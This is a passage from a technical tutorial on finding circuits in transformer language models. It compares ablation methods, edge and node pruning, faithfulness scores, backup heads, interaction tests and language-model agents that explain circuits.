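| Q | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

P looks five times as important as Q under zero ablation but only a quarter as important under mean ablation. So a researcher who scores edges with zero ablation and then prunes them with mean ablation is using the wrong ranking.

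*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much this matters in a network small enough to ablate every connection. The network models the fruit fly's visual system to estimate the direction of motion, and has 604 adjustable types of connection. Dhawan ablated each type separately in ten trained versions of the network, for two behaviours, and compared the real effects with the gradient estimates.

| Replacement the EAP estimate assumed | Replacement in the real ablation | Spearman correlation |
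|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 |
| Zero | Average from other stimuli | 0.13 |
| Average from other stimuli | Average from other stimuli | 0.87 |

The mismatched estimate is almost useless for ranking all the connections, while the matched estimate, which uses the same method with the right replacement, works well. The mismatch does less harm when the goal is only to find the most important connections. A connection from the true top 20 outranks one from outside it 93% of the time with the mismatched estimate and 97% with the matched one. Even the matched estimate puts only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

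A perfect ranking wouldn't be enough either. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero and checked whether the network still detected motion correctly on at least six of eight clips. When connections were ranked by the true effect of ablating each one alone, the network needed a median of 320 of the 604 to pass. Each effect was measured with all the other connections intact, so the ranking gives little information about which connections can work together without the rest. The network is a recurrent vision model rather than a transformer, so the figures may not carry over to language models, but single ablations leave the rest of the network intact there too, which creates the same mismatch.

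### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning treats the choice of edges as an optimization problem. Bhaskar and colleagues look for the circuit C that minimizes

E[ D(p_M ‖ p_C) ], subject to 1 − |C|/|M| ≥ c

where p_M and p_C are the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, |C| and |M| count their edges, and c is the share of edges to remove. The base model's weights stay fixed. Each edge from j to i gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and component i receives

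Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the normal activation and ỹ_j the one from the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces it. Values in between mix the two, which lets gradient descent adjust all the masks together. This helps with edges that matter only in combination, which ACDC and EAP score one at a time.

An L0 penalty controls the size of the circuit by counting the masks that are not zero. This count has no useful gradient, so the usual solution is to draw each mask at random from a distribution that stretches slightly below 0 and above 1, then clip it to the range from 0 to 1. Many masks then equal exactly 0 or 1, and the penalty can use the probability that each mask is above 0, which does have a useful gradient. After training, a cutoff such as 0.5 sets every mask to 0 or 1.

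Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with 96.6% of the edges removed:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. At this size, ACDC's and EAP's circuits do worse than that, so they hardly explain the task. The gap was much smaller on simpler tasks.

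"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, on questions such as whether "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" is true. When the prompt gave a written instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model, and it gave the same answer as the full model 90% of the time. A separate search with worked examples in the prompt found a circuit of 1,464 edges. The two circuits share 653 edges, far more than chance would produce, which suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms with both kinds of prompt. The experiment needed 32 H100 processors because training masks on edges requires keeping every earlier component's output in memory. Even a thousand edges are too many for a person to interpret easily.

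### Pruning down to single neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, put masks on nodes instead of edges. They mask whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons, all in one training run. If a block's mask is 0, everything inside it goes too. The training loss is

L = KL(model ‖ circuit) + λ Σ_i L0(m_i)

where m_i is the mask of node i and λ, which differs between heads, neurons and blocks, sets how hard the penalty pushes towards removal. This adds only about 55,000 trainable numbers to GPT-2 small. It used 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP.

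| Method, on IOI | Attention heads kept (of 144) | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 116 | 2.45 | −0.18 |
| Edge Pruning | 41 | 0.36 | 3.21 |
| Node pruning | 21 | 0.60 | 3.20 |

The full model's logit difference is 3.18, so node pruning preserves the choice between the two names with half as many heads as Edge Pruning. But its KL divergence is higher, so it changes the rest of the output distribution more. The number of heads also understates the circuit's size, because the circuit keeps all twelve MLP layers and, according to the layer-by-layer results, about two thirds of the neurons inside them. Node pruning did better on the task of completing a war's end year, with 28 heads and a KL divergence of 0.006.

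Haider and colleagues acknowledge that node masks don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information. Node pruning can therefore support the claim that a set of nodes is enough for the behaviour, but it can't test claims about the connections between them.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues showed that a faithfulness score such as 87% depends on how one runs the test as well as on the circuit. They list six choices: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to destroy a clean run or restore a corrupted one; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

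The 87% is the original score of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. They ablated nodes, replaced them with averages and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices without changing the circuit:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With separate treatment of token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the original hypothesis best.
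- Replacing activations with values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating every token position outside and inside the specified ones alike also lowered it.
- Across the different methods, some scores came out below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The score also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a single average can hide a poor explanation.

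Some of this variation reflects different questions rather than errors. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. Its program was known because a compiler had written it into the weights. One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. This edge counts as part of the circuit when it is ablated with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not when it is ablated with values from another input, which changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same ablation that the search methods used, the methods recovered it perfectly. Similarly, for IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to make the model produce a name as well as pick the right one, while a circuit tested with mean ablation only has to pick the right name.

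So a faithfulness score should be reported with the method used to compute it, and two scores are comparable only if their methods match. It seems safest to report results for several types of ablation, along with the spread over prompts, and to treat a circuit as unproven if it is faithful under only one type of ablation.

### A subnetwork that performs the task another way

A learned mask can find a small subnetwork that gets the right answers in a different way from the intact model. The training loss compares only outputs, so the kept components don't have to behave as they do when the whole model runs. This can happen in at least three ways.

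Ablation can activate a backup, as in the four-head example. Training a mask on the output does not favor {A, S} over {B, S}.

The replaced components can also contribute to a circuit's performance. Wang and colleagues found that heads in layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from 1) carry a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Haider and colleagues' circuit for the same task has no attention heads in layers 2 to 9, yet it chooses between the names as well as the full model. A plausible explanation is that the removed heads still deliver activations from the corrupted prompt. If that prompt repeats its name in the same position, those activations still point to the right position, and the heads look unnecessary because the corrupted run supplies what they would have computed.

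Dhawan's fly network is a more extreme case. When the replacement was each connection's average on the *same* stimulus, a greedy search found circuits that passed the test in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The other 13 could not have processed the image by themselves. The averages had carried information about the stimulus into the network.

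Finally, choosing what to remove can produce behaviour that wasn't there. Suppose ten irrelevant components each change the logit difference by 0.3 on the training prompts, five raising it and five lowering it. In the intact model, these effects cancel out. A mask that keeps only the five positive ones raises the logit difference by 1.5, which looks like the effect of a real mechanism. Adjusting thousands or millions of masks creates many opportunities for this mistake. Testing on new prompts would expose it if the effects were due to chance in the training prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test prompts for this reason, whereas earlier work had usually tested circuits on the examples used to find them.

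Comparing each kept component's activations in the pruned run with its activations in the intact model can reveal a backup or a leak. In the example, B writes 2 in the pruned run and 0 in the intact one, so its contribution appears only after pruning. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal backups or leaks, because they work on new prompts too. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

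### Choosing between circuits by their scores

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks, measuring faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. It scores how well the circuits perform separately from how closely they match the model. This distinction is useful because a circuit with faithfulness above 100% does well on the first score and badly on the second. Gradient-based attribution and learned masks performed best.

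Claudia Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), checking whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits tested, those built into a model by design largely met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The tests at least define what counts as failure, unlike a percentage without a cutoff.

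Both approaches still rely on ablating part of the model. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues asked whether the scores pick the better of two circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and ten in small models with known circuits. For each task they took many circuits of equal size and measured two things:

- Faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, as the KL divergence from the intact model.
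- Behaviour on 100 other prompts, as the share of answers that match the intact model's, with activations from other prompts as replacements. (On the end-year task, they counted correct answers instead.)

They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour. The table gives results for pairs of circuits that the same method found in the pretrained models. Edge-SP is an earlier method that learns a mask over edges.

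| Method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is how much worse the chosen circuit behaves, in percentage points. In the columns for values from other prompts, sampling noise probably explains many of the reversals, since an average loss of one or two points on 100 prompts amounts to one or two answers. EAP-IG has the highest rate of reversals in those columns, perhaps because its circuits are nearly all equally good and therefore hard to rank. The zero-ablation results are a more serious problem, because a researcher who compares circuits by zero ablation would often choose the one that does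 worse under the other test.

Misranking doesn't depend on the search method. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping random components in and out of published ones, and still found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks. Changing the measure doesn't help much either. KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the discovered pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

They call their explanation context distortion. The kept components receive replaced inputs that create conditions never found in the intact model, and these conditions may impair one circuit less than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal values of some excluded connections in both circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones when restored. For 60 of those pairs, restoring about 5% of the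 connection groups was enough.

This supports the explanation, but each pair got up to 50 attempts with different sets of connections. Running the same search on pairs that were ranked correctly would show how much the 96 means. If it reversed those rankings nearly as often, the 96 would mainly show that the rankings are unstable. The behavioural test is itself a pruning test, so it can't show which circuit the intact model uses. A circuit that relies on a backup would pass both tests.

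### Models trained to have few connections

Pruning an ordinary model often leaves a circuit too large to read. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

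The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes, replaced the removed nodes with their averages over the training data, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed accuracy. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model did not compensate for its loss.

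Some circuits are small enough to follow completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

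The circuit for nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If the full model does the same, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. The full model made both mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because it comes from the full model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

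Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, but the evidence is weak because other counting methods could also fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to dense ones more directly. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and a dense model at every layer. Then they changed a single node in the sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model. Switching the sparse model's "double quote" signal to "single quote" made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

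These edits show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects the quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes the mark with the same 9 edges. Testing that would require ablating the corresponding parts of the dense model, because the sparse model is in effect another replacement model. The tests were also small, with two tasks and a four-layer dense model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about dense models. It reports that a large share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of the dense models tested. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow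 but important behaviours such as refusal or deception.

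## Repeating pruning and intervention in rounds

A circuit can pass a pruning test and still leave out components that the behaviour depends on. If two components do the same job, ablating either one changes nothing, so a search that ablates them one at a time may discard both. To find such components, researchers need further rounds in which they use earlier results to choose which components to change together. They can't try every combination because there are far too many, and a search through enough of them will turn up effects that are only noise.

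### Inputs that replace, require or add to each other

Suppose a component has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 1 in the clean run and 0 when ablated. If the component outputs max(a, b), either input is enough to produce a 1, as in a logical OR. If it outputs min(a, b), both inputs must be 1, as in a logical AND. It may also add them.

| Output | Both on | One on | Neither on | Fall when one is removed | Rise when one is restored |
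|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a and b are both 1 in the clean run. Setting one of them to 0 doesn't change max(a, b), which acts as an OR, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers min(a, b), which acts as an AND, by 1, and setting the other to 0 as well changes nothing more. Noising one input at a time therefore misses the inputs to an OR. Denoising starts with both inputs at 0 and restores one at a time, so it finds the inputs to an OR and misses those to an AND.

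Removing both inputs together gives a direct measure of how they combine. If Δ is the fall in the output, then

interaction = Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for max(a, b), 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for min(a, b) and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the sum. A positive interaction suggests that either input can replace the other, and a negative one suggests that both are needed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a denoising run to existing search methods, which roughly doubles the work. They then compare the circuit found by noising with one of equal size found by denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

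The combined search was tested on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, on three tasks including IOI. Its circuits were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But ablating them did more damage than ablating the noising-only circuits, so the combined search had left fewer alternative routes outside the circuit.

The improvement was largest for EAP, which estimates the effect of each edge with all the others intact and so scores both edges of an OR gate at zero. ACDC keeps whichever of the two it tests second. Which one Edge Pruning keeps depends on the starting values of its masks.

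This explains why repeated searches disagree. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two Edge Pruning circuits found by noising differed in about 90 more edges than two found by the combined search. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Researchers can compare runs as a first check that takes little compute, because an edge that appears in only some runs may belong to an OR.

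The edge labels depend partly on the method used to assign them. Removing a single OR edge had little effect on the output, as expected, but the definition partly guarantees this result, since an OR edge is one that noising failed to find. Real activations also vary by degree, so an ADDER edge that narrowly misses the cutoff in one direction will look like an AND or an OR. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges, so the proportions partly reflect the search method.

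Other combinations don't fit the scheme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. With both inputs on, removing either raises the output from 0 to 1. With both off, restoring either does the same. Both searches therefore find both edges, and the scheme misclassifies XOR as addition. The direction of the change would distinguish them, because removing an additive input lowers the output, but KL divergence doesn't show whether the output rose or fell.

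In their IOI results, OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. A researcher looking for a head's substitutes, to ablate them together with it, can therefore start with heads that do similar work.

### Self-repair

Both inputs to an OR are active in the clean run, but a backup may stay inactive until another component fails. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the IOI circuit that take over when the heads that normally copy the right name are turned off. McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023.

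An idle backup is harder to find than an OR. In the four-head example from the discussion of pruning, head B is a backup that adds 2 only if A is off. Ablating B has no effect because B writes nothing while A is on. Restoring B in a corrupted run has no effect either, because its saved clean value is zero. The experimenter can find B only by ablating A and looking at what the other heads do.

An experimenter can measure compensation by comparing a component's direct effect on the output with its total effect. This means ablating the component twice, once with all later components held at their normal activations and once with them allowed to change. In the four-head example, ablating A has an effect of 2 if B is held at zero and no effect if B can change, so B compensates for all the damage.

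Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study, examined three neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They chose these neurons because gradient estimates had badly underrated them. They patched neurons on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with values from a prompt about Beijing and China. Two of the three had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. If both effects had the same sign, later components cancelled about 81% and 92% of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect. These cases are extreme, and the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

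When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient can make an important neuron look irrelevant. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, estimate every component's effect again, and average the absolute values over the layers. If the cancelling effect passes through the blocked layer, the direct effect shows up in that estimate. The method takes one backward pass per layer.

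A cancelling response can have causes other than a backup. Later layers might dampen strong signals from any source. Normalization can also enlarge the remaining contributions. Repeating the ablation with the original denominators would show whether this happened.

### A procedure for the rounds

The following order starts with the cheapest tests. The researcher writes down a prediction before each step and revises the circuit after it.

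1. Ablate each component alone in the clean run, then restore each alone in the corrupted run. Keep any component that has a clear effect in either direction.
2. Ablate each important component and record how much every other component contributes to the answer. Any that contribute more than before are suspected backups. Ablate the original component together with each suspect and calculate the interaction.
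3. Switch off everything found so far. If the model still shows some of the behaviour, run the circuit search again on what is left.
4. Ablate random subsets of the discarded components, once with the circuit running and once with it switched off.
5. Test the final circuit on prompts that no earlier step used.

In the four-head example, suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The steps then give:

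| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head alone | Only S matters (3 falls to 2) | S belongs in the circuit |
| Restore each head alone | A adds 2 and S adds 1 | A belongs too |
| Ablate A and read the other heads | B's contribution rises from 0 to 2 | B is a suspected backup |
| Ablate A and B | 3 falls to 1 | The interaction is 2, so B replaces A |
| Ablate A, B and S | 3 falls to 0 | Nothing is left to explain |

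Noising alone would have produced a circuit containing only S, which reproduces a third of the behaviour. Adding denoising gives {A, S}, and B appears only in the second round.

The final hypothesis should list B separately, because B writes nothing in the intact model. A and S are enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer, but stopping the model from giving such answers would also require disabling B. The same distinction applies to any circuit that appears in step 3. Switching off the first circuit can push the model into a state that never occurs naturally, and the new circuit may work only in that state.

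### Random subsets of the discarded components

Even a good search discards most of the model, and checking every discarded component separately can be impossible. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Instead of checking each component, their diagnostic puts an upper limit on the effect of anything the search may have missed.

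They set aside the components with the highest estimated effects and draw random subsets of the remainder, including each component with probability p. They patch all the components in a subset at once and record the effect. For each component n, the estimated effect is

average effect of subsets with n − average effect of subsets without n

The other components appear equally often on both sides of the comparison, so if effects are additive, theirs cancel out on average. Every run gives information about every component, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of components.

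The researcher tries to reject the null hypothesis that component n has an effect of at least θ, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no effect. Suppose the estimate for n is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. With many samples, the 99% upper limit is about 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.057. The researcher computes this limit for every discarded component and reports the largest. Testing more components doesn't make a falsely reassuring result more likely, because the claim that nothing important is missing requires every limit to be below θ.

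Redundancy violates the assumption that effects add up. Suppose X and Z are both among the discarded components, and the model's performance drops by 1 only if both are ablated. Ablating a subset that contains X then causes this drop only if the subset also contains Z, which happens with probability p, so the estimated effect of X is p. At p = 0.5 the effect is easy to notice, but at p = 0.01 it is probably lost in the noise. A high p is also a problem, because ablating half the discarded components at once can damage the model in ways unrelated to X or Z.

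If X is instead a backup for a component inside the circuit, the test will miss it at any p, because X stays inactive while the circuit is running. Step 4 therefore repeats the test with the circuit switched off.

### Too many combinations

GPT-2 small is a small model, but its 156 heads and MLP layers form 156 × 155 / 2 = 12,090 pairs and 156 × 155 × 154 / 6 = 620,620 triples. If testing one combination for one behaviour takes a tenth of a second, the pairs take 20 minutes, the triples 17 hours and all sets of four about four weeks. The model's roughly 32,000 edges form over 500 million pairs, which would take more than a year and a half.

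Adding up the effects of changing components one at a time may approximate their combined effect reasonably well for some attention heads, but it fails badly for MLP layers. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated the interaction between two components by subtracting the sum of their single effects from the effect of changing both together. They measured gender bias in GPT-2 small by comparing the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. For pairs of attention heads in three layers, the interactions reached only about 0.005, on a measure that rises to about 0.12 when 40% of the heads are changed. For pairs of whole MLP layers on another bias dataset, they ranged from about −37 to +11.

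To avoid testing every combination, Yan and colleagues learn a mask m for each component, much as Edge Pruning does for edges, except that here 0 keeps the normal activation and 1 inserts the one from a contrasting prompt. They minimize

1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

where ℓ is the joint effect on the chosen measure. The λ₁ term favours fewer components. The λ₂ term pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, since m(1 − m) is zero at both ends and largest at 0.5. Both weights grow during training, and the search stops once the number of masks above 0.5 has fallen to a target set in advance.

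The table gives results for selecting 20% of the heads in GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a dataset of sentences about people in different occupations. A higher effect means the selected heads together change the bias more.

| Method | Joint effect | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.153 | 7 minutes |
| Heads with the largest single effects | 0.201 | 2.8 minutes |
| Greedy search, adding one head at a time | 0.224 | 6 hours |
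| Learned masks | 0.218 | 1.6 minutes |

Ranking by single effects achieves about a tenth less than the greedy search, and the learned masks recover most of that difference in a fraction of the time. But gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best possible set, and the method needs tuning.

Searching for the largest joint effect also carries a risk. With MLP neurons, the measure kept rising almost exponentially after the ranking by single effects had levelled off. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that their method finds the critical neurons. But a probability ratio can also rise sharply because the model has entered an abnormal state, and a search that maximizes the ratio will favour such states. The neurons it selects can change the bias, but they may not be what produces it in the intact model.

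### Shrinking the search first

Discarding unpromising components before starting the expensive search also saves time. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first prunes attention heads using two scores that take only a few runs to compute. One score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The other uses weights and activations on the clean prompts alone. *APP* keeps every head that either score selects, then traces paths through those heads by patching.

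This removes 56% of the heads on average and reduces computation by 60% to 93%. It would save even more in a search over pairs, where keeping 63 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads reduces the number of pairs from 10,296 to 1,953.

However, heads dropped in the first step can't return. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the shortened search recovered 86% of the heads in the full search's circuit. In GPT-2 large it recovered only 48%, and its circuit restored 68% of the original logit difference, compared with 93% for the full search. Backup heads that are inactive on both the clean and corrupted prompts are especially at risk, because comparing the prompts gives them a score of zero and only the other score can keep them from being pruned. Anyone who prunes first should therefore also look for backups among the discarded heads.

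*MechRL* replaces the fixed scores with a pruning policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that score highest under EAP-IG. At each step it removes between 1 and 30 edges, or all the remaining outgoing edges of one component, and then runs the model once to measure how faithful the result is. While choosing a batch, it rescores the remaining edges after each pick, so it can avoid removing two edges that matter only together.

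After training on twelve behaviours, the policy found circuits for seven new ones without further training. Across ten behaviours, 30% to 50% of the edges it kept would be missing from a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG scores alone. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten. This suggests the policy had learned something about which edges work together.

*MechRL* does not yet find small circuits efficiently. It uses about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but ACDC's circuits were smaller for nine of the ten behaviours. Training the policy took about 600,000 runs, and adapting it to a new behaviour takes about 40,000 more. The policy never restores an edge it has cut, so it can't correct an early mistake.

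For each of the seven new behaviours, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running reduced faithfulness to about zero, so no backup outside the circuit could take over. But these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and ablating that many at random might also do serious damage. The paper tested keeping a random set of edges but doesn't report the effect of removing such a set.

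### Removing whole paths

Ablating one component can mislead in two further ways. In preemption, one cause hides another that would have produced the same result. In non-transitivity, A affects B and B affects the answer, yet changing A leaves the answer unchanged, for example because A also has an opposite effect on the answer through another route. To address these problems, *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ablates whole paths rather than single components.

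They first split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts. An MLP layer's output depends jointly on all its inputs, so they write it as separate outputs plus a correction:

mlp(attn + x) = mlp(attn) + mlp(x) + compensation

They then use ACDC to find circuits for small groups of prompts that involve a skill, such as repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text. For each prompt they make two altered versions, one with the skill removed and one reduced to the last token. A path counts as part of the skill if it often appears in the circuit for the original prompt but not in the circuit for either altered version.

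Removing the 325 to 622 paths selected for a skill stopped the model from producing its original answer on almost all prompts. Removing 500 random paths from the same circuits had much less effect. This is good evidence that the selected paths matter as a group. However, they were selected by how often they appear, which doesn't measure how much each path contributes.

The compensation term is a more basic difficulty. Like an error term in a local replacement model, it makes the match exact only until the experimenter changes something. For example, a single ReLU neuron with attn = 2 and x = −1 outputs ReLU(1) = 1, which splits into 2 + 0 with a compensation of −1. If attention is then removed, the real neuron outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. But the split version gives 0 − 1 = −1 if the compensation stays the same, as one would expect from the paper's claim that ablating a path leaves everything outside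 it unchanged.

### Agents that propose and run interventions

Rounds also take a lot of human time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do some of the work. Its system, HYVE, receives a circuit and explains one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, forms a hypothesis about its role, writes and runs code for an intervention, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it tries again, up to three times.

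The test set contained 84 small transformers with known circuits and 163 labelled components. The highest accuracy was 79% for assigning components to one of five general roles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 83% for describing tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came when they tried to test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests averaged 1.24. Code errors are likely to become rarer as models improve, but a poorly designed test that runs without an error is harder to notice.

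A fixed procedure seems to help mainly by forcing the agent to intervene. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model as HYVE but no prescribed steps. It described the tasks correctly as often as HYVE did, but performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model under study. An accurate description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has tested a mechanism.

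They also tried HYVE on a circuit of ten components, including redundant heads, that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten explanations correct and two partly correct. They judged one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct and seven wrong, often because it treated activations that predicted the answer as if they caused it. Explanations from an agent therefore need the same checks as those from a person, and the record should include the interventions that failed.

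### When to stop

Many of these systems stop when they reach a limit. Yan and colleagues' method stops at a chosen number of components. HYVE tries up to three hypotheses for a component and, if none succeeds, keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. These limits control the amount of computation, but reaching one doesn't show whether the circuit is complete.

It would be better to set conditions based on the evidence before the first round. For example, a researcher might stop when all of these hold:

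- Ablating everything found so far leaves no more of the behaviour than the corrupted run shows.
- The random-subset test limits the effect of any discarded component to less than 5% of the full logit difference, with the circuit on and off.
- Two rounds in a row have added no component whose effect also appears on new prompts.

An oversized circuit can easily meet the first condition, so the researcher should also check that each component is needed in at least one of the tested conditions. If time or money runs out first, the researcher should report that the search is unfinished and list the candidates that remain untested.

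### How repeated searching produces false discoveries

Suppose the components in GPT-2 small don't interact, and a researcher tests all 12,090 pairs at the usual 5% significance level. About 600 pairs will appear to interact by chance. Testing all triples would produce about 31,000 false positives. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the measurements are independent, the largest apparent interaction among the pairs will be about 0.39, which the researcher could easily mistake for an important backup.

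The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 4 in a million for all the pairs. Real interactions may then be too weak to pass. Testing only 20 suspected backups raises the threshold to 0.0025, but the researcher has to choose them without looking at the measurements that will test them. Otherwise the search has in effect covered all the pairs, and the correction should count them all.

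Revising a hypothesis after each failure has a similar effect. If a weak test passes a wrong hypothesis 20% of the time, an agent that tries three wrong hypotheses has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting at least one accepted. The agent may then report only the hypothesis that passed. Keeping a count of all the hypotheses, components, layers and steering factors tried makes the other attempts visible.

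Testing on new prompts is the best protection against noise, though it doesn't reveal idle backups. On new prompts, the apparent interaction of 0.39 would average zero, and a real interaction that chance had inflated would shrink to its true size. If the circuit fails on these prompts and the researcher revises it in response, the next test needs another new set.

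## Controls and held-out tests for a causal claim

An effect that recurs on new prompts is probably not noise, but it may be unrelated to the proposed mechanism. For example, removing a dozen features can damage a model no matter which features they are. To support a particular mechanism with a successful intervention, researchers need to show that similar interventions elsewhere have less effect, and that the result holds in all the cases the claim covers.

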